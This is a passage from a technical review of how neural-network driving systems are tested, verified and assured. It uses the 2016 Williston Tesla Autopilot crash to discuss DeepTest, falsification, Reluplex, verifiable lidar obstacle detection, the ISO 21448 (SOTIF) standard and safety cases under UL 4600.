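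Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, a group that included two of the DeepXplore researchers, removed the need for a second network. They could not state the correct steering angle for every possible picture, but they knew that the angle should hardly change if fog appears in the same scene. Software testers call a rule of this kind a metamorphic relation. Theirs was:

(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE_orig

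θ̂ᵢ is the steering angle the human driver chose for picture i, and θₜᵢ is the network's angle for the altered picture. MSE_orig is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered pictures, and λ sets how much extra error to tolerate. A violation counts as an erroneous behaviour.

The researchers altered pictures in nine ways. They brightened them by adding between 10 and 100 to every pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. They changed the contrast, blurred, shifted, scaled, sheared and rotated the pictures, and added rain and fog with Photoshop filters. A search then combined alterations, keeping those that raised neuron coverage. This raised coverage from 46 to 88 per cent in the image-processing part of one network.

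They tested three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a contest run by Udacity, an online education company. The table shows the errors they counted with λ set to 5.

| Network | Single alterations | Rain | Fog | Combinations found by the search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rambo (second) | 49 | 27 | 4,112 | 666 | 4,854 |
| Chauffeur (third) | 152 | 650 | 201 | 89 | 1,092 |
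| Epoch (sixth) | 129 | 64 | 135 | 65 | 393 |
| All three | 330 | 741 | 4,448 | 820 | 6,339 |

Nearly two-thirds of the errors came from one network in fog. The researchers checked the reports by hand and judged 130 to be false alarms. The totals depend heavily on the tolerance, λ. For single alterations, the count falls from 23,391 at λ = 1 to 3 at λ = 10.

Even the middle setting, a λ of 5, is lenient. Tian and colleagues scaled the steering angles so that 1 stands for 25 degrees, the most the car could steer. Chauffeur's mean squared error was 0.06, so this setting allows a squared error of 0.30, which corresponds to a steering error of about 14 degrees. Drivers at highway speed never turn the front wheels that far, so the test would have missed many smaller but dangerous errors.

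When the researchers retrained Epoch with rainy and foggy pictures added to its training data, its error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on other foggy pictures and from 0.13 to 0.07 on rainy ones. They made the test pictures with the same filters as the training pictures, so the gain in real fog could be smaller.

### The white truck and the bright sky

Both papers repeated Tesla's first explanation of the crash. Pei and colleagues, citing a July 2016 Electrek article, wrote that Autopilot missed the trailer because of its height and its "white color against a brightly lit sky". They also wrote that Tesla's test set had not included such cases. Tian and colleagues attributed the crash to image contrast and quoted a January 2017 New York Times article. The papers appeared in May and August 2017, after NHTSA had reported that the camera's classifier relied on images of the backs of vehicles.

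Which test would have helped depends on why the system missed the trailer. If poor contrast hid it, a useful test would vary the brightness of pictures of trailers until the network fails, which both tools can do. If the classifier had never learned to recognize the side of a trailer, adding fog or darkness to pictures of cars from behind would not expose the gap. The starting pictures would first have to include a crossing truck.

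Carmakers already knew of this limit, so the crash was also an odd example of a rare case that testers had not foreseen. Neither team tested braking, since their driving networks only steered.

The tools are still useful, because networks do fail in rain and poor light. But the two papers addressed familiar scenes that look different, while the failure at Williston mainly involved an object the system was not built to recognise.

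### Does neuron coverage predict failures?

Other researchers soon refined the measure. As *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains, one version divides each neuron's output range in training into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts outputs that fall outside that range. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) also describes a family of measures based on pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers.

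Better coverage is useful only if it comes with fewer undiscovered failures, and the evidence that it does is weak. The title of a 2019 paper gives its conclusion: *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. Robustness here means that a network keeps giving the right answer when its input changes slightly.

The original papers contain signs of the same problem. The ordinary test set reached 100 per cent neuron coverage on the networks that detect malicious PDF files, yet DeepXplore found between 789 and 1,253 files on which those networks disagreed. In DeepTest, 100 unaltered road pictures activated 97 per cent of the neurons in Rambo's largest component, and Rambo later made the most errors.

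Tian and colleagues supported their use of coverage by showing that it correlated with steering angle. The correlation was a strong 0.78 for Epoch but only −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. With thousands of pictures, even correlations that weak are statistically significant. A correlation with steering angle also does not show that tests with higher coverage find more mistakes.

An example from DeepXplore suggests why counting activated neurons one at a time can miss errors. A network that sorts pictures into cars and faces might mistake a clown for a car because of his red nose. An ordinary face activates the neuron for "nose", and a red car activates the neuron for "red". Those two pictures cover both neurons without testing the combination that causes the error.

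Coverage may still make a search more varied. When Pei and colleagues included coverage in their search on handwritten digits, they found fewer disagreements (776 instead of 871 in one run), but the altered pictures differed more from the originals. That supports using coverage to guide a search, but not using a high coverage score as evidence that a network is safe.

### Searching for a crash in simulation

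A wrong answer about one picture does not always cause a crash. Dreossi and colleagues looked for the wrong answers that do. They simulated a car with automatic emergency braking as it approached a stationary vehicle, and wrote the requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how quantities change over time:

G ¬(dist(t) ≤ 0)

G means "at all times" and dist(t) is the distance to the vehicle ahead, so the formula means that the car must never hit that vehicle. Engineers can write such a requirement without referring to trucks or pixels, even when they cannot specify what the network should see.

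The method is called falsification, because it searches for a run that breaks the requirement. It works in five steps:

1. Simulate the car with a classifier that is always right. If it still crashes, the classifier is not to blame.
2. Simulate it with a classifier that is always wrong. If it stays safe even then, the classifier does not matter in that situation.
3. Keep the starting speeds and distances that are safe in the first case and unsafe in the second. In this "region of uncertainty", a mistake by the classifier can cause a crash.
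4. Generate pictures that fit the region, varying the other car's position and the brightness, and find those that the real network gets wrong.
5. Run the full simulation with those mistakes and see which of them end in a collision.

In the first experiment, the simulated car used radar within 30 metres and a camera with an image network called AlexNet beyond that. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. When the simulated car started at 25 mph, 40 metres away, and the camera image was a dim picture of a car in the middle of the road, it crashed. At 28 mph and 50 metres, the same kind of mistake was harmless. Another network, Inception-v3, failed to recognise a car less than 5 metres away, but this did not matter because the system used radar at that range.

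The result also depends on the rest of the simulated car. A car braking firmly at 0.7 g from 25 mph stops in about 9 metres, so a real car that relied on radar from 30 metres should have been able to stop. The simulated controller evidently braked late or gently.

The second experiment used a network trained to spot cows on the road. It classified 95 per cent of its validation pictures correctly, but most of the misclassified pictures that the search found led the car to hit the cow.

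The researchers acknowledge that falsification can find failures but cannot prove that none exist. It also explores only the variations that someone has chosen. For the road scene, the researchers varied the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. For the cow, they also varied the direction it was facing. A search that rotated the vehicle ahead in the same way might well have found the failure at Williston without any change to its collision formula.

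### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification aims to prove that a statement holds for every input in a stated range. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for networks that use a common type of neuron, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). A ReLU is active when it passes on a positive sum unchanged and inactive when it turns a negative sum into zero. If every neuron's state were known, the network would reduce to linear equations, which computers solve quickly. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

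Their program avoids most of the combinations. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear problems, and starts with trial values that may violate the rule for some neurons. It repairs these violations one by one and splits the problem into active and inactive cases only when it has to.

Researchers applied Reluplex to 45 networks of 300 neurons each, prototypes of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Earlier tools had handled networks with 10 or 20 hidden neurons. Reluplex proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does when that aircraft is close and on a collision course.

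Such statements are possible because each network has only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft. The inputs to a network that processes camera images are pixels, and no single pixel gives the distance to a truck. For images, researchers therefore usually prove a narrower property called local robustness, which means that the network's answer for a given image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount.

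A yearly competition tracks what verification tools can do. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give results for classifiers that researchers trained to be easy to verify. The last column of the table shows the share of test pictures that a network classified correctly and for which the leading tool also proved local robustness.

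| Picture set | Largest change allowed per pixel, out of 255 | Correct | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels) | 2 | 83.5 per cent | 66.0 per cent |
| CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels) | 8 | 57.2 per cent | 35.5 per cent |
| TinyImageNet (64 × 64 pixels) | 1 | 41.2 per cent | 27.8 per cent |

These proofs cover every possible pattern of change within the limit, which testing cannot do, but the limits are small. The smallest brightening in DeepTest added 10 to each pixel, more than any limit in the table. Networks trained to tolerate larger changes were also much less accurate. Across six such networks, the tool failed to reach an answer within 1,000 seconds for 5 per cent of the pictures.

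Verification tools have improved a great deal since Reluplex. Its aircraft problems originally took from seconds to days each, and they now have a time limit of 116 seconds. The 2026 competition included a network with 138 million parameters, though some of its tasks allowed changes to only one pixel. The competition also included a simplified version of YOLO, a network that locates objects in a picture. This version's input was 52 by 52 pixels, about 1/370 as many as the one-megapixel camera in Brown's Tesla recorded.

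The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, was "vibe-coded", meaning its developers had an AI write the program. Verification tools can have bugs too, and the organisers counted wrong or unsupported answers from eight of the 13 entrants, including one from the winner. In the long term, they aim to have every tool produce a proof that others can check.

A robustness proof also starts from an image with a known label. It can show that a network will still recognise a particular trailer when the image is slightly noisy, but not that the network recognises trailers in general.

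### A simple check beside the learned system

Another group, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), accepted that they could not verify the learned software and added something simpler alongside it. Their paper, *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, reviewed four fatal crashes in which cars under automated control failed at the basic task of establishing that something was there. The obstacles were a truck, a white semi-trailer, a crash attenuator and a pedestrian whom the software kept reclassifying.

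They argue that a car can avoid a collision without knowing what an obstacle is. Staying out of the area each obstacle occupies is the same as staying out of all those areas combined, so the car needs to know only the combined area, not the obstacles' labels or the boundaries between them. Labels still help it predict movements and drive smoothly.

This allows a much simpler detector. The researchers analysed an existing program that works on data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The program uses geometry to separate points on flat ground from points on anything that sticks up. Because its rules are explicit, the researchers could work out which obstacles it is certain to detect, in a condition of this form:

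y ≥ a·x + b

Here y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and a and b depend on the lidar. The farther away an obstacle is, the taller it must be for detection to be certain. Given a minimum obstacle height, engineers can calculate the range within which detection is guaranteed, and from that the highest safe speed.

If the guarantee extends to 60 metres, the system takes half a second to react, and the car brakes at 0.7 g, the car can stop in time from about 57 mph. At Brown's speed of 74 mph, the guarantee would have to extend to 96 metres. A carmaker can specify and verify numbers like these, but not a learned definition of a truck.

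The approach requires lidar, which the 2016 Model S lacked, and its guarantee holds only under stated constraints on the road and the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues treat underestimating an obstacle's distance as harmless to collision avoidance, but a car that brakes hard too early can be hit from behind. The check also has to judge whether an object is high enough to drive under. This judgement was critical at Williston, where the trailer was high enough to clear the car's bonnet but not its roof.

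*Perception Simplex* (2022) combines a verifiable obstacle detector with a learned system. The learned software drives, and the verifiable layer handles obstacles it misses. The design follows Simplex, an older engineering pattern in which a simple, trusted controller backs up a complex one. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies the idea to air taxis, using lidar to check the landing site for obstacles.

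*Certified Control* (2021), by researchers at MIT, the Toyota Research Institute and a Brazilian university, divides the work differently. The main controller, which may use any learned software, must supply evidence that its intended action is safe. A small monitor checks this evidence, called a certificate, but does no perception of its own. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so the monitor can be small enough to verify formally. Its developers demonstrated this with a certificate based on lidar data. Both designs still depend on the lidar working, and they show only that the car will avoid a defined set of collisions, not that it will drive well.

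### Networks that drive end to end

Some driving systems now use a single network to turn camera images directly into steering and braking, an approach called end to end. Tesla has built recent versions of Full Self-Driving this way. The networks in DeepXplore and DeepTest were small early examples that only steered. An end-to-end network need not produce an intermediate result that engineers can check, such as "vehicle ahead", so they may have to judge it by how the car behaves.

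Tests of behaviour still work, because DeepTest's rule compares steering angles and the collision formula used by Dreossi and colleagues applies to any simulated car, whatever software drives it. Formal proofs are much harder to extend. Ladner and colleagues still describe verifying neural networks as an open problem, and their driving-related tasks use the simplified YOLO and a set of small traffic-sign classifiers.

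The closest thing to an end-to-end driver in their report is a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. Proving anything about every possible image is impractical, so researchers attached a second network that generates the camera's view from four numbers. Two give the aircraft's sideways position and heading, and two represent changes in the surroundings. The tools then have to check only the possible values of those numbers. The proof applies only to views the generator can produce. If the generator's training pictures never included a truck on the taxiway, the proof doesn't cover that case, much as the Tesla's classifier didn't cover the side of a trailer.

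An independent lidar check is easier to add than Certified Control because it needs only the sensor and access to the brakes, regardless of how the main network works. With Certified Control, an end-to-end network would have to learn to produce a certificate as well as drive.

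## A safety standard for systems that fail without a fault

Better tests of a network do not help if its makers never decided that the car must either brake for a crossing truck or stay off roads where trucks cross. ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), addresses such gaps in a design. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued a provisional version, ISO/PAS 21448, in January 2019 and the full standard in June 2022. The provisional version, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2019), was mainly for emergency braking and systems at Levels 1 and 2. The full standard (ISO, 2022) covers every level of automation.

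### What SOTIF adds to functional safety

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, covers faults that stop a system from working as its engineers intended. It is based on the assumption that a system is safe when it works as intended. SOTIF covers the hazards that arise when that assumption is wrong. For example, functional safety applies if a car hits a truck because a circuit in its radar failed, while SOTIF applies if the radar worked but its software mistook the truck's echo for a road sign's and discarded it.

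ISO defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from "functional insufficiencies". An insufficiency of specification is something the engineers left out when they described what the system should do, such as an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor with too short a range. Either one does harm only when something on the road activates it, which ISO calls a triggering condition (in 2019, a "triggering event"). The standard also covers misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee, but not deliberate tampering.

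ISO grants that one could describe an insufficiency as a kind of systematic fault, but the two need different remedies. A second camera protects against the failure of the first, but if both cameras use a classifier that has learned to recognize only the backs of vehicles, both will miss the side of a trailer.

### Four areas of scenarios

ISO sorts driving scenarios by whether the engineers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. The examples here are for automatic braking.

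| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the car ahead slows, and the system brakes | Area 2: a truck crosses the road, and the system does not react |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a situation nobody considered, which the system happens to handle | Area 3: a situation nobody considered, in which the system fails |

The aim is to shrink Areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers move a scenario from Area 2 to Area 1 by improving the function or by restricting its use. They shrink Area 3 by searching for scenarios that cause failures, and each one they find moves to Area 2. ISO asks for this search "as much as possible with an acceptable level of effort", so it does not expect Area 3 to disappear.

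NHTSA reported in 2011 that prototype braking systems failed in tests with crossing vehicles. The crossing truck was therefore already in Area 2, the category for known hazardous scenarios, when Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015, and the Williston crash did not reveal a scenario new to the industry.

### Specifying Autopilot and finding its hazards

Under the standard, a team starts by writing down what the function is for, when it may be on, what it needs from the driver and the road, and every known limitation. For Autopilot, this would have exposed a disagreement about which roads it was meant for. Tesla told NHTSA that it had designed Autosteer for highways with a centre divider and clear lane markings, which describes US-27A, but one part of the owner's manual ruled that road out. To settle on one description, the team would have had to decide what the car should do about traffic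 from side roads. Tesla's manual was less specific about cross traffic than BMW's manual for the 2016 7-Series, which warned drivers that the cruise control did not slow down for it.

The team then lists what the car could do that would hurt someone, without yet considering the causes. One entry for Autopilot would be that the car keeps its speed while a vehicle blocks the lane. Engineers judge how severe the harm could be and whether those involved could prevent it, but they do not assign the A to D integrity levels of ISO 26262. At 74 mph the harm is probably fatal, and an alert driver could often prevent it but an inattentive one could not. The team may stop here only if no harm would result or people could generally control the situation, neither of which was true of this hazard.

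At this stage the team also sets an acceptance criterion, a limit on the risk it will tolerate. ISO suggests deriving the criterion from accident statistics or from similar systems already on the road.

### The triggering condition and the misuse

Engineers look for triggering conditions in two ways. They start from the known limits of each component and look for scenarios that would expose them, and they start from road conditions and foreseeable misuse and look for weaknesses. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to a collision-avoidance function on a hardware-in-the-loop rig, which connects real components to a simulated environment.

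The first direction leads quickly to the Williston crash. Autopilot's camera recognised vehicles from behind, so the obvious question is when a driver would meet one from the side. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), the triggering condition for a missed object includes the object itself and anything that helped to hide it, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. Tesla and Mobileye were in effect disputing whether the bright sky was part of the triggering condition. The Delray Beach crash happened in the dark, which suggests that the side of a trailer was enough.

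ISO distinguishes two kinds of misuse. Direct misuse can help cause a system's hazardous behaviour. For example, a driver might switch the system on outside the conditions in its manual, which ISO counts as misuse whether or not the car could have prevented it. Indirect misuse does not cause the behaviour but makes it harder to control, as when the driver of a Level 2 car falls asleep. Brown's drive probably involved both kinds.

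| Element of ISO's model | At Williston |
|---|---|
| Performance insufficiency | The camera recognised vehicles from behind, and automatic emergency braking needed its agreement |
| Triggering condition | The side of a trailer across the lane |
| Direct misuse | Autosteer on a road with junctions, contrary to one part of the manual |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car held 74 mph without warning or braking |
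| Indirect misuse | A driver who, the NTSB concluded, was not paying attention |
| Insufficiency in driver monitoring | The steering-wheel check could not show where he was looking |
| Triggering condition for that insufficiency | A brief touch of the wheel, which satisfied the check |

ISO gives a similar example, a Level 2 highway system with a camera that monitors the driver. Harm occurs only if the driver is inattentive, one triggering condition keeps the camera from detecting this, and another makes the car steer wrongly. A team can therefore prevent the harm by preventing any one of the three.

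### Changing the design

The measures ISO lists include better sensors and algorithms, limits on when the function works, handing control back to the driver, and steps against misuse. Three of these would have addressed the Williston hazard.

Detecting crossing traffic would have removed the performance insufficiency, but it risked more false alarms, and Mobileye did not expect to offer it before 2018. ISO's detailed example for automatic braking covers such a false alarm, in which the car brakes for no reason and the car behind hits it. The team in the example aims to prevent any false braking that lasts longer than 340 milliseconds.

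Tesla could have limited Autopilot to certain roads in 2015, since the car already classified roads. ISO recommends restricting a function in conditions it cannot handle safely, and detecting when the car is leaving its operational design domain. The restriction would have had to cover cruise control as well as Autosteer.

Monitoring the driver would have addressed the indirect misuse, but ISO's 2019 text gives weak guidance on this. In its example, drivers come to rely on a lane-keeping function and take their hands off the wheel. The development team adds a touch sensor to the wheel and warns drivers who let go. A long test drive then shows that only someone who deliberately alters the wheel can fool the sensor, so the team accepts the remaining risk. A touch sensor, like Tesla's torque check, cannot detect where the driver is looking. A team that followed this example might still have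 released a car that let Brown look away.

ISO also counts better information for the driver as a measure, with the user manual as its example. Tesla had already taken that step.

### Testing, release and monitoring

**Verification** covers the known scenarios. The team would drive the car towards a dummy truck crossing a test track, as NHTSA did after the crash, and see it fail. If they had restricted Autosteer to certain roads, they would then check that it did not switch on along a sample of roads with junctions. Tesla's software classed US-27A as "preferred" for Autopilot, so this test could also have exposed a classification that ignored side roads.

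Validation is the search for scenarios nobody has thought of, through long drives, fleet tests and randomised simulation. To decide how much driving is enough, ISO uses a formula from software reliability research, the same one Kalra and Paddock used for fatal crashes. The team chooses the highest acceptable rate of hazardous incidents and the confidence it wants, then calculates how far the car must drive without an incident. If the limit were as low as the death rate in human driving, that distance would be hundreds of millions of miles. If an incident happens early in the test, the distance still to drive can be longer than the original total.

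ISO acknowledges that such distances can be impractical, and lets teams count simulated miles and experience with similar systems. Teams can also account for how rarely a failure causes harm. In the false-braking example, the team multiplies the average distance between rear-end crashes by the chance that a false alarm causes one. If one false alarm in ten caused a crash, the required distance would fall to a tenth. A team could treat missed trucks similarly, by estimating how often a truck crosses too close to the car and the driver does not brake. The result would depend heavily on the team's assumptions about how attentive drivers are.

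Professional test drivers know that they must watch the car, so they may never become inattentive in the way that matters for safety. ISO therefore suggests something like a blind trial, in which the company tells drivers that they are testing the sound system.

ISO's 2019 text recommends accepting a system for release if the tests covered every specified use, the car can reach a safe state even under foreseeable misuse, and testing revealed no hazardous behaviour. If hazardous behaviour did appear, the team may still recommend conditional acceptance if it has evidence that the risk is not unreasonable.

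Autopilot without road limits could not have earned full acceptance, because it would have failed the test with the crossing dummy. A strict reviewer would have rejected it, since a car that does not detect the truck cannot bring itself to a safe state when the driver is not looking. A lenient reviewer could have accepted it conditionally, on the grounds that the warnings kept drivers attentive and attentive drivers would brake. NHTSA reasoned much like this in 2017.

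Monitoring in use became a separate clause of the standard in 2022. The clause requires makers to watch for SOTIF problems after customers start using the function, and to resolve them. Judged by this clause, Tesla should have considered limiting the roads where Autopilot could be used after the Williston crash, but version 8 of its software added no such limits.

### How a team in 2015 could have missed the hazard

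A competent team would have found the triggering condition, because the 2011 tests had documented it. The team would more likely have misjudged how controllable the hazard was. Engineers who assume that the driver is watching will treat a missed truck as an error the driver can correct. ISO's 2019 text leaves room for this optimistic assumption, because it says only that a team "can" consider a delayed reaction or none.

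The specification could also lead the team to miss the hazard. If it said that Autosteer was for roads without junctions, crossing trucks would fall outside the design conditions, and the analysis could omit them until someone asked what happens if drivers use the system elsewhere. According to NHTSA, Tesla's engineers had considered both inattentive drivers and use on unsuitable roads. The danger comes from the combination of the two. Either might look tolerable alone, since an attentive driver can brake for a crossing truck and an inattentive driver meets few of them on a road without junctions.

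The team might not have found the combination by using ISO's checklists. An annex to the 2019 text lists conditions to consider when building scenarios, including trucks, medians and pedestrians crossing the road. It includes vehicles ahead, alongside and oncoming, but none crossing the car's path. The closest entry is "crossover road". ISO notes that the list is incomplete, but it published the list more than two and a half years after the crash.

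### When the drafting began

SOTIF began as a subgroup within the second revision of ISO 26262, according to Automotive IQ's *SOTIF*. ISO originally planned it as Part 14 of that standard, according to Automotive IQ's *Rethinking Autonomous Vehicle Functional Safety Standards*, but its scope and complexity delayed the revision so much that it became a separate document. The same ISO working group published both standards, according to Hengl's *Interview with Andreas Knapp* (2023).

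It is unclear exactly when the work began. One working draft is dated 24 February 2017, nine months after the crash and seven months before the NTSB's report. The concern behind the work predates the crash. In 2015, Bergenhem, Johansson and colleagues argued in *How to Reach Complete Safety Requirement Refinement for Autonomous Vehicles* that automated driving would make it harder to show that safety requirements were complete, and that ISO 26262 needed new activities to deal with this. Automotive IQ quotes engineers from Volvo and a Swedish research institute who made a very similar argument and referred to a "SOTIF initiative". Automotive IQ does not date these remarks, but if they are from 2015, the initiative was under way before Brown died.

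The 2019 text does not mention Tesla or any particular crash. None of the 11 entries in its numbered bibliography is an accident report. The false-braking example comes from a 2012 conference presentation. The 2022 bibliography includes accident databases, a RAND report on measuring automated vehicle safety and a paper co-written by Mobileye's Shashua, but no crash investigation.

Some passages in the standard would fit the Williston crash well. The 2019 introduction gives driver inattention at Level 2 as an example of foreseeable misuse, and another example describes a driver using a highway function in a city, where the function misses a red light. The drafters may have had Autopilot in mind, but these problems were familiar before 2016. *AV Safety Ventures Beyond ISO 26262* (Yoshida, 2019) describes the group's motive more generally, as avoiding unreasonable risk when nothing malfunctions.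 The evidence suggests that the standard grew out of the revision of ISO 26262. The crash may have added urgency, but these documents do not show that it did.

### Unknown scenarios and acceptable risk

A team cannot count the scenarios that nobody has thought of, so it cannot show directly that Area 3 is small. ISO instead uses the distance formula to limit how often failures occur, without listing them. Like Kalra and Paddock's calculation, this works only while the software and its use stay the same. Engineers can also search for scenarios more systematically. *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* adapts a hazard analysis method that examines how parts of a system, including the driver, interact. Such methods find more scenarios but cannot show how many remain.

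In September 2025, a delegate from Tsinghua University told a United Nations working party that unknown scenarios persist even after extensive testing. According to UNECE's *SOTIF and ADS Driving Safety Evaluations* (2025), the delegate proposed a "SOTIF index" that would measure how completely a manufacturer had covered known hazards and how credible its evidence was on unknown ones. Requirements would tighten from level 1.0 to 4.0, much as emission standards did. An index would make companies easier to compare, but someone would still have to estimate the part that covers unknown hazards.

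Makers also set their own acceptance criteria. ISO offers them principles, such as the French rule that a new system should be "globally at least as good" as existing ones. Under that rule a maker can accept more risk from one hazard if it reduces another, so a system that prevented many rear-end crashes could pass even if it failed to detect crossing trucks. If traffic data are lacking, the maker may choose a target and justify it. After ISO presented the 2019 specification to the UN working party, government experts discussed how to define an acceptable minimum level of safety, according to the session report on ISO's *Safety of The Intended Functionality (SOTIF)* (2019).

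This freedom can reasonably be defended, because the standard applies to both parking aids and robotaxis, and no single number would suit both. In the 2019 text, only the stated objectives of each clause are binding, and a company claims compliance by arguing that it has met them, much as it would in a safety case. A written argument gives a regulator or a court something to challenge, but this benefit is smaller if only the company sees it.

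*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) questions the definition of safety. It argues that assuring a system only within stated conditions is not enough when no human drives, because the automation must then, by default, keep the vehicle inside those conditions. The Williston crash suggests that the point also applies to Level 2, where the driver has that job and may not do it. ISO partly addresses the objection by treating use outside the stated conditions as foreseeable misuse.

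Engineers have also complained that the standard gives too little guidance on testing. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that the 2019 text lists aspects of perception to test but doesn't explain how to test them. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* found no details in a later draft on how to combine simulation with track and road tests. These gaps are easier to fix than the problem of unknown scenarios, because other standards can supply the methods.

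### AI, automated driving and the next edition

ISO's 2019 text includes a two-page annex on machine learning. The annex warns that a trained system may learn coincidental patterns in its data, and suggests checking the system against pictures collected and labelled separately.

In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Simkin (2021) compared its planned scope with that of ISO 21448. ISO 21448 covers insufficiencies in the function as a whole, while ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on undesired behaviour caused by a vehicle's AI components. The two overlap, because the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 also includes weaknesses in AI algorithms in its scope.

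ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers automated driving systems. ISO (2021) described it to the UN working party as an overview of the steps for developing and validating a vehicle with a safe automated driving system. It is not aimed at supervised systems such as Autopilot, for which ISO 21448 remains the main reference.

ISO is now revising ISO 21448. *Road vehicles*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, gives 14 October 2025 as the start date. *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, ISO's project page for the second edition, still has the 2022 scope, which includes foreseeable misuse and Levels 1 to 5. According to DIN, the same working group has also been revising the part of ISO 26262 on managing functional safety since October 2024.

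## Safety cases, test scenarios and approval rules

A company that follows ISO 21448 has to argue in writing that it has met the standard's objectives. A safety case extends that kind of argument to everything that could make a vehicle dangerous. Since 2016, standards bodies and regulators have made safety cases central to their rules for automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5). Rules for supervised systems such as Autopilot have developed separately.

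### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety cases come from other industries. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that the operators of British platforms submit a safety case to the regulator.

A safety case starts from a claim, such as "the car stops for a stationary vehicle in its lane from 50 mph". The evidence consists of test records, fault analyses and crash data. The argument gives reviewers the reasons why this evidence is enough, for instance because the test runs included wet roads, worn brakes and vehicles of many shapes.

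Engineers usually start with one broad claim and divide it into narrower ones until each can be settled with evidence. Many draw these claims as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for goals, reasoning and evidence. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that these diagrams help reviewers find gaps but offer little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough.

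### A safety case for Autopilot in 2016

For Autopilot, the broad claim would be that this Level 2 system is acceptably safe on the roads where drivers can switch it on. "Acceptably safe" needs a measure, and one option is to require that cars using the system have no more fatal crashes per mile than the same models driven by hand on the same roads.

| Narrower claim | Evidence it needs | Position in 2016 |
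|---|---|---|
| Faults in the electronics do not make the car dangerous | Fault analyses and tests | No known gap; neither agency found a failure |
| The car brakes for slower vehicles in its lane | Track tests and crash records | Largely supported by NHTSA's track tests after the crash |
| The car brakes for vehicles crossing its path | Track tests with a crossing dummy | **Missing**; the tests NHTSA later ran contradicted the claim |
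| The system switches on only where nothing crosses | Checks of the road-classification software on real roads | **Missing**; drivers could use Autosteer on any road with lane markings |
| Drivers notice what the system misses and react in time | Long studies of ordinary owners, including their response to silent failures | **Missing**; the car checked only for hands on the wheel |
| Drivers know what the system cannot do | Tests of owners' understanding | **Missing** from the public record; Tesla relied on its manual and on-screen messages |
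| Crash records confirm all this | Crashes and miles by type of road, open to outside checks | **Missing**; Tesla's mileage mixed all roads, and only Tesla could read the logs |

The safety case covers crossing trucks if the car brakes for them, the software keeps the system off roads where they cross, or the driver reliably reacts. Tesla had not published convincing evidence for any of these.

A rough calculation shows how reliable the driver must then be for the safety case to hold. Suppose a truck pulls out dangerously close once every 5 million miles on roads like US-27A, and every truck the driver misses causes a death. The first figure is invented, but any real safety case would need an estimate of it. A fleet would meet 20 such trucks in 100 million miles. To keep the added risk to 0.1 deaths over that distance, about a tenth of the national rate, drivers could miss at most one truck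 in 200.

The drivers in Volvo's track experiment had only about three seconds to react, so their failure rate of 28 per cent does not apply to the Williston crash. The experiment does show that a carmaker cannot assume a failure rate as low as one in 200.

### UL 4600

Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety standards organisation, published UL 4600 in 2020. It was the first standard written around a safety case for self-driving vehicles, and Philip Koopman led its development. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) requires the safety case to be built on claims and to cover essentially everything that matters to safety.

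UL 4600 contains long lists of prompts, such as hazards to consider and mistakes that earlier projects made, and the company must deal with each relevant one or justify leaving it out. It does not prescribe a test or a pass mark. Koopman told Underwriters Laboratories that this approach gives companies flexibility while the technology is changing quickly. However, a company can satisfy the standard and still miss something. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, and expects design teams to add to the lists.

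The company assesses its own safety case first, and then an independent assessor examines it. The assessor checks whether the argument is complete and whether the evidence supports it, but does not need to test the car again. The assessor may work for the same company if they are independent of the team that built the system. After release, the company must keep measuring whether its claims still hold. If the safety case assumes that the software misses a pedestrian no more than once in a given number of miles, and the cars miss pedestrians more often, the company must revisit the case.

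The second edition of UL 4600, from March 2022, revised the requirements on hazards, sensors and object tracking, and changed the term "self-audit" to "self-assessment" (Underwriters Laboratories, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, 2022). The third edition, from March 2023, added coverage of self-driving trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023).

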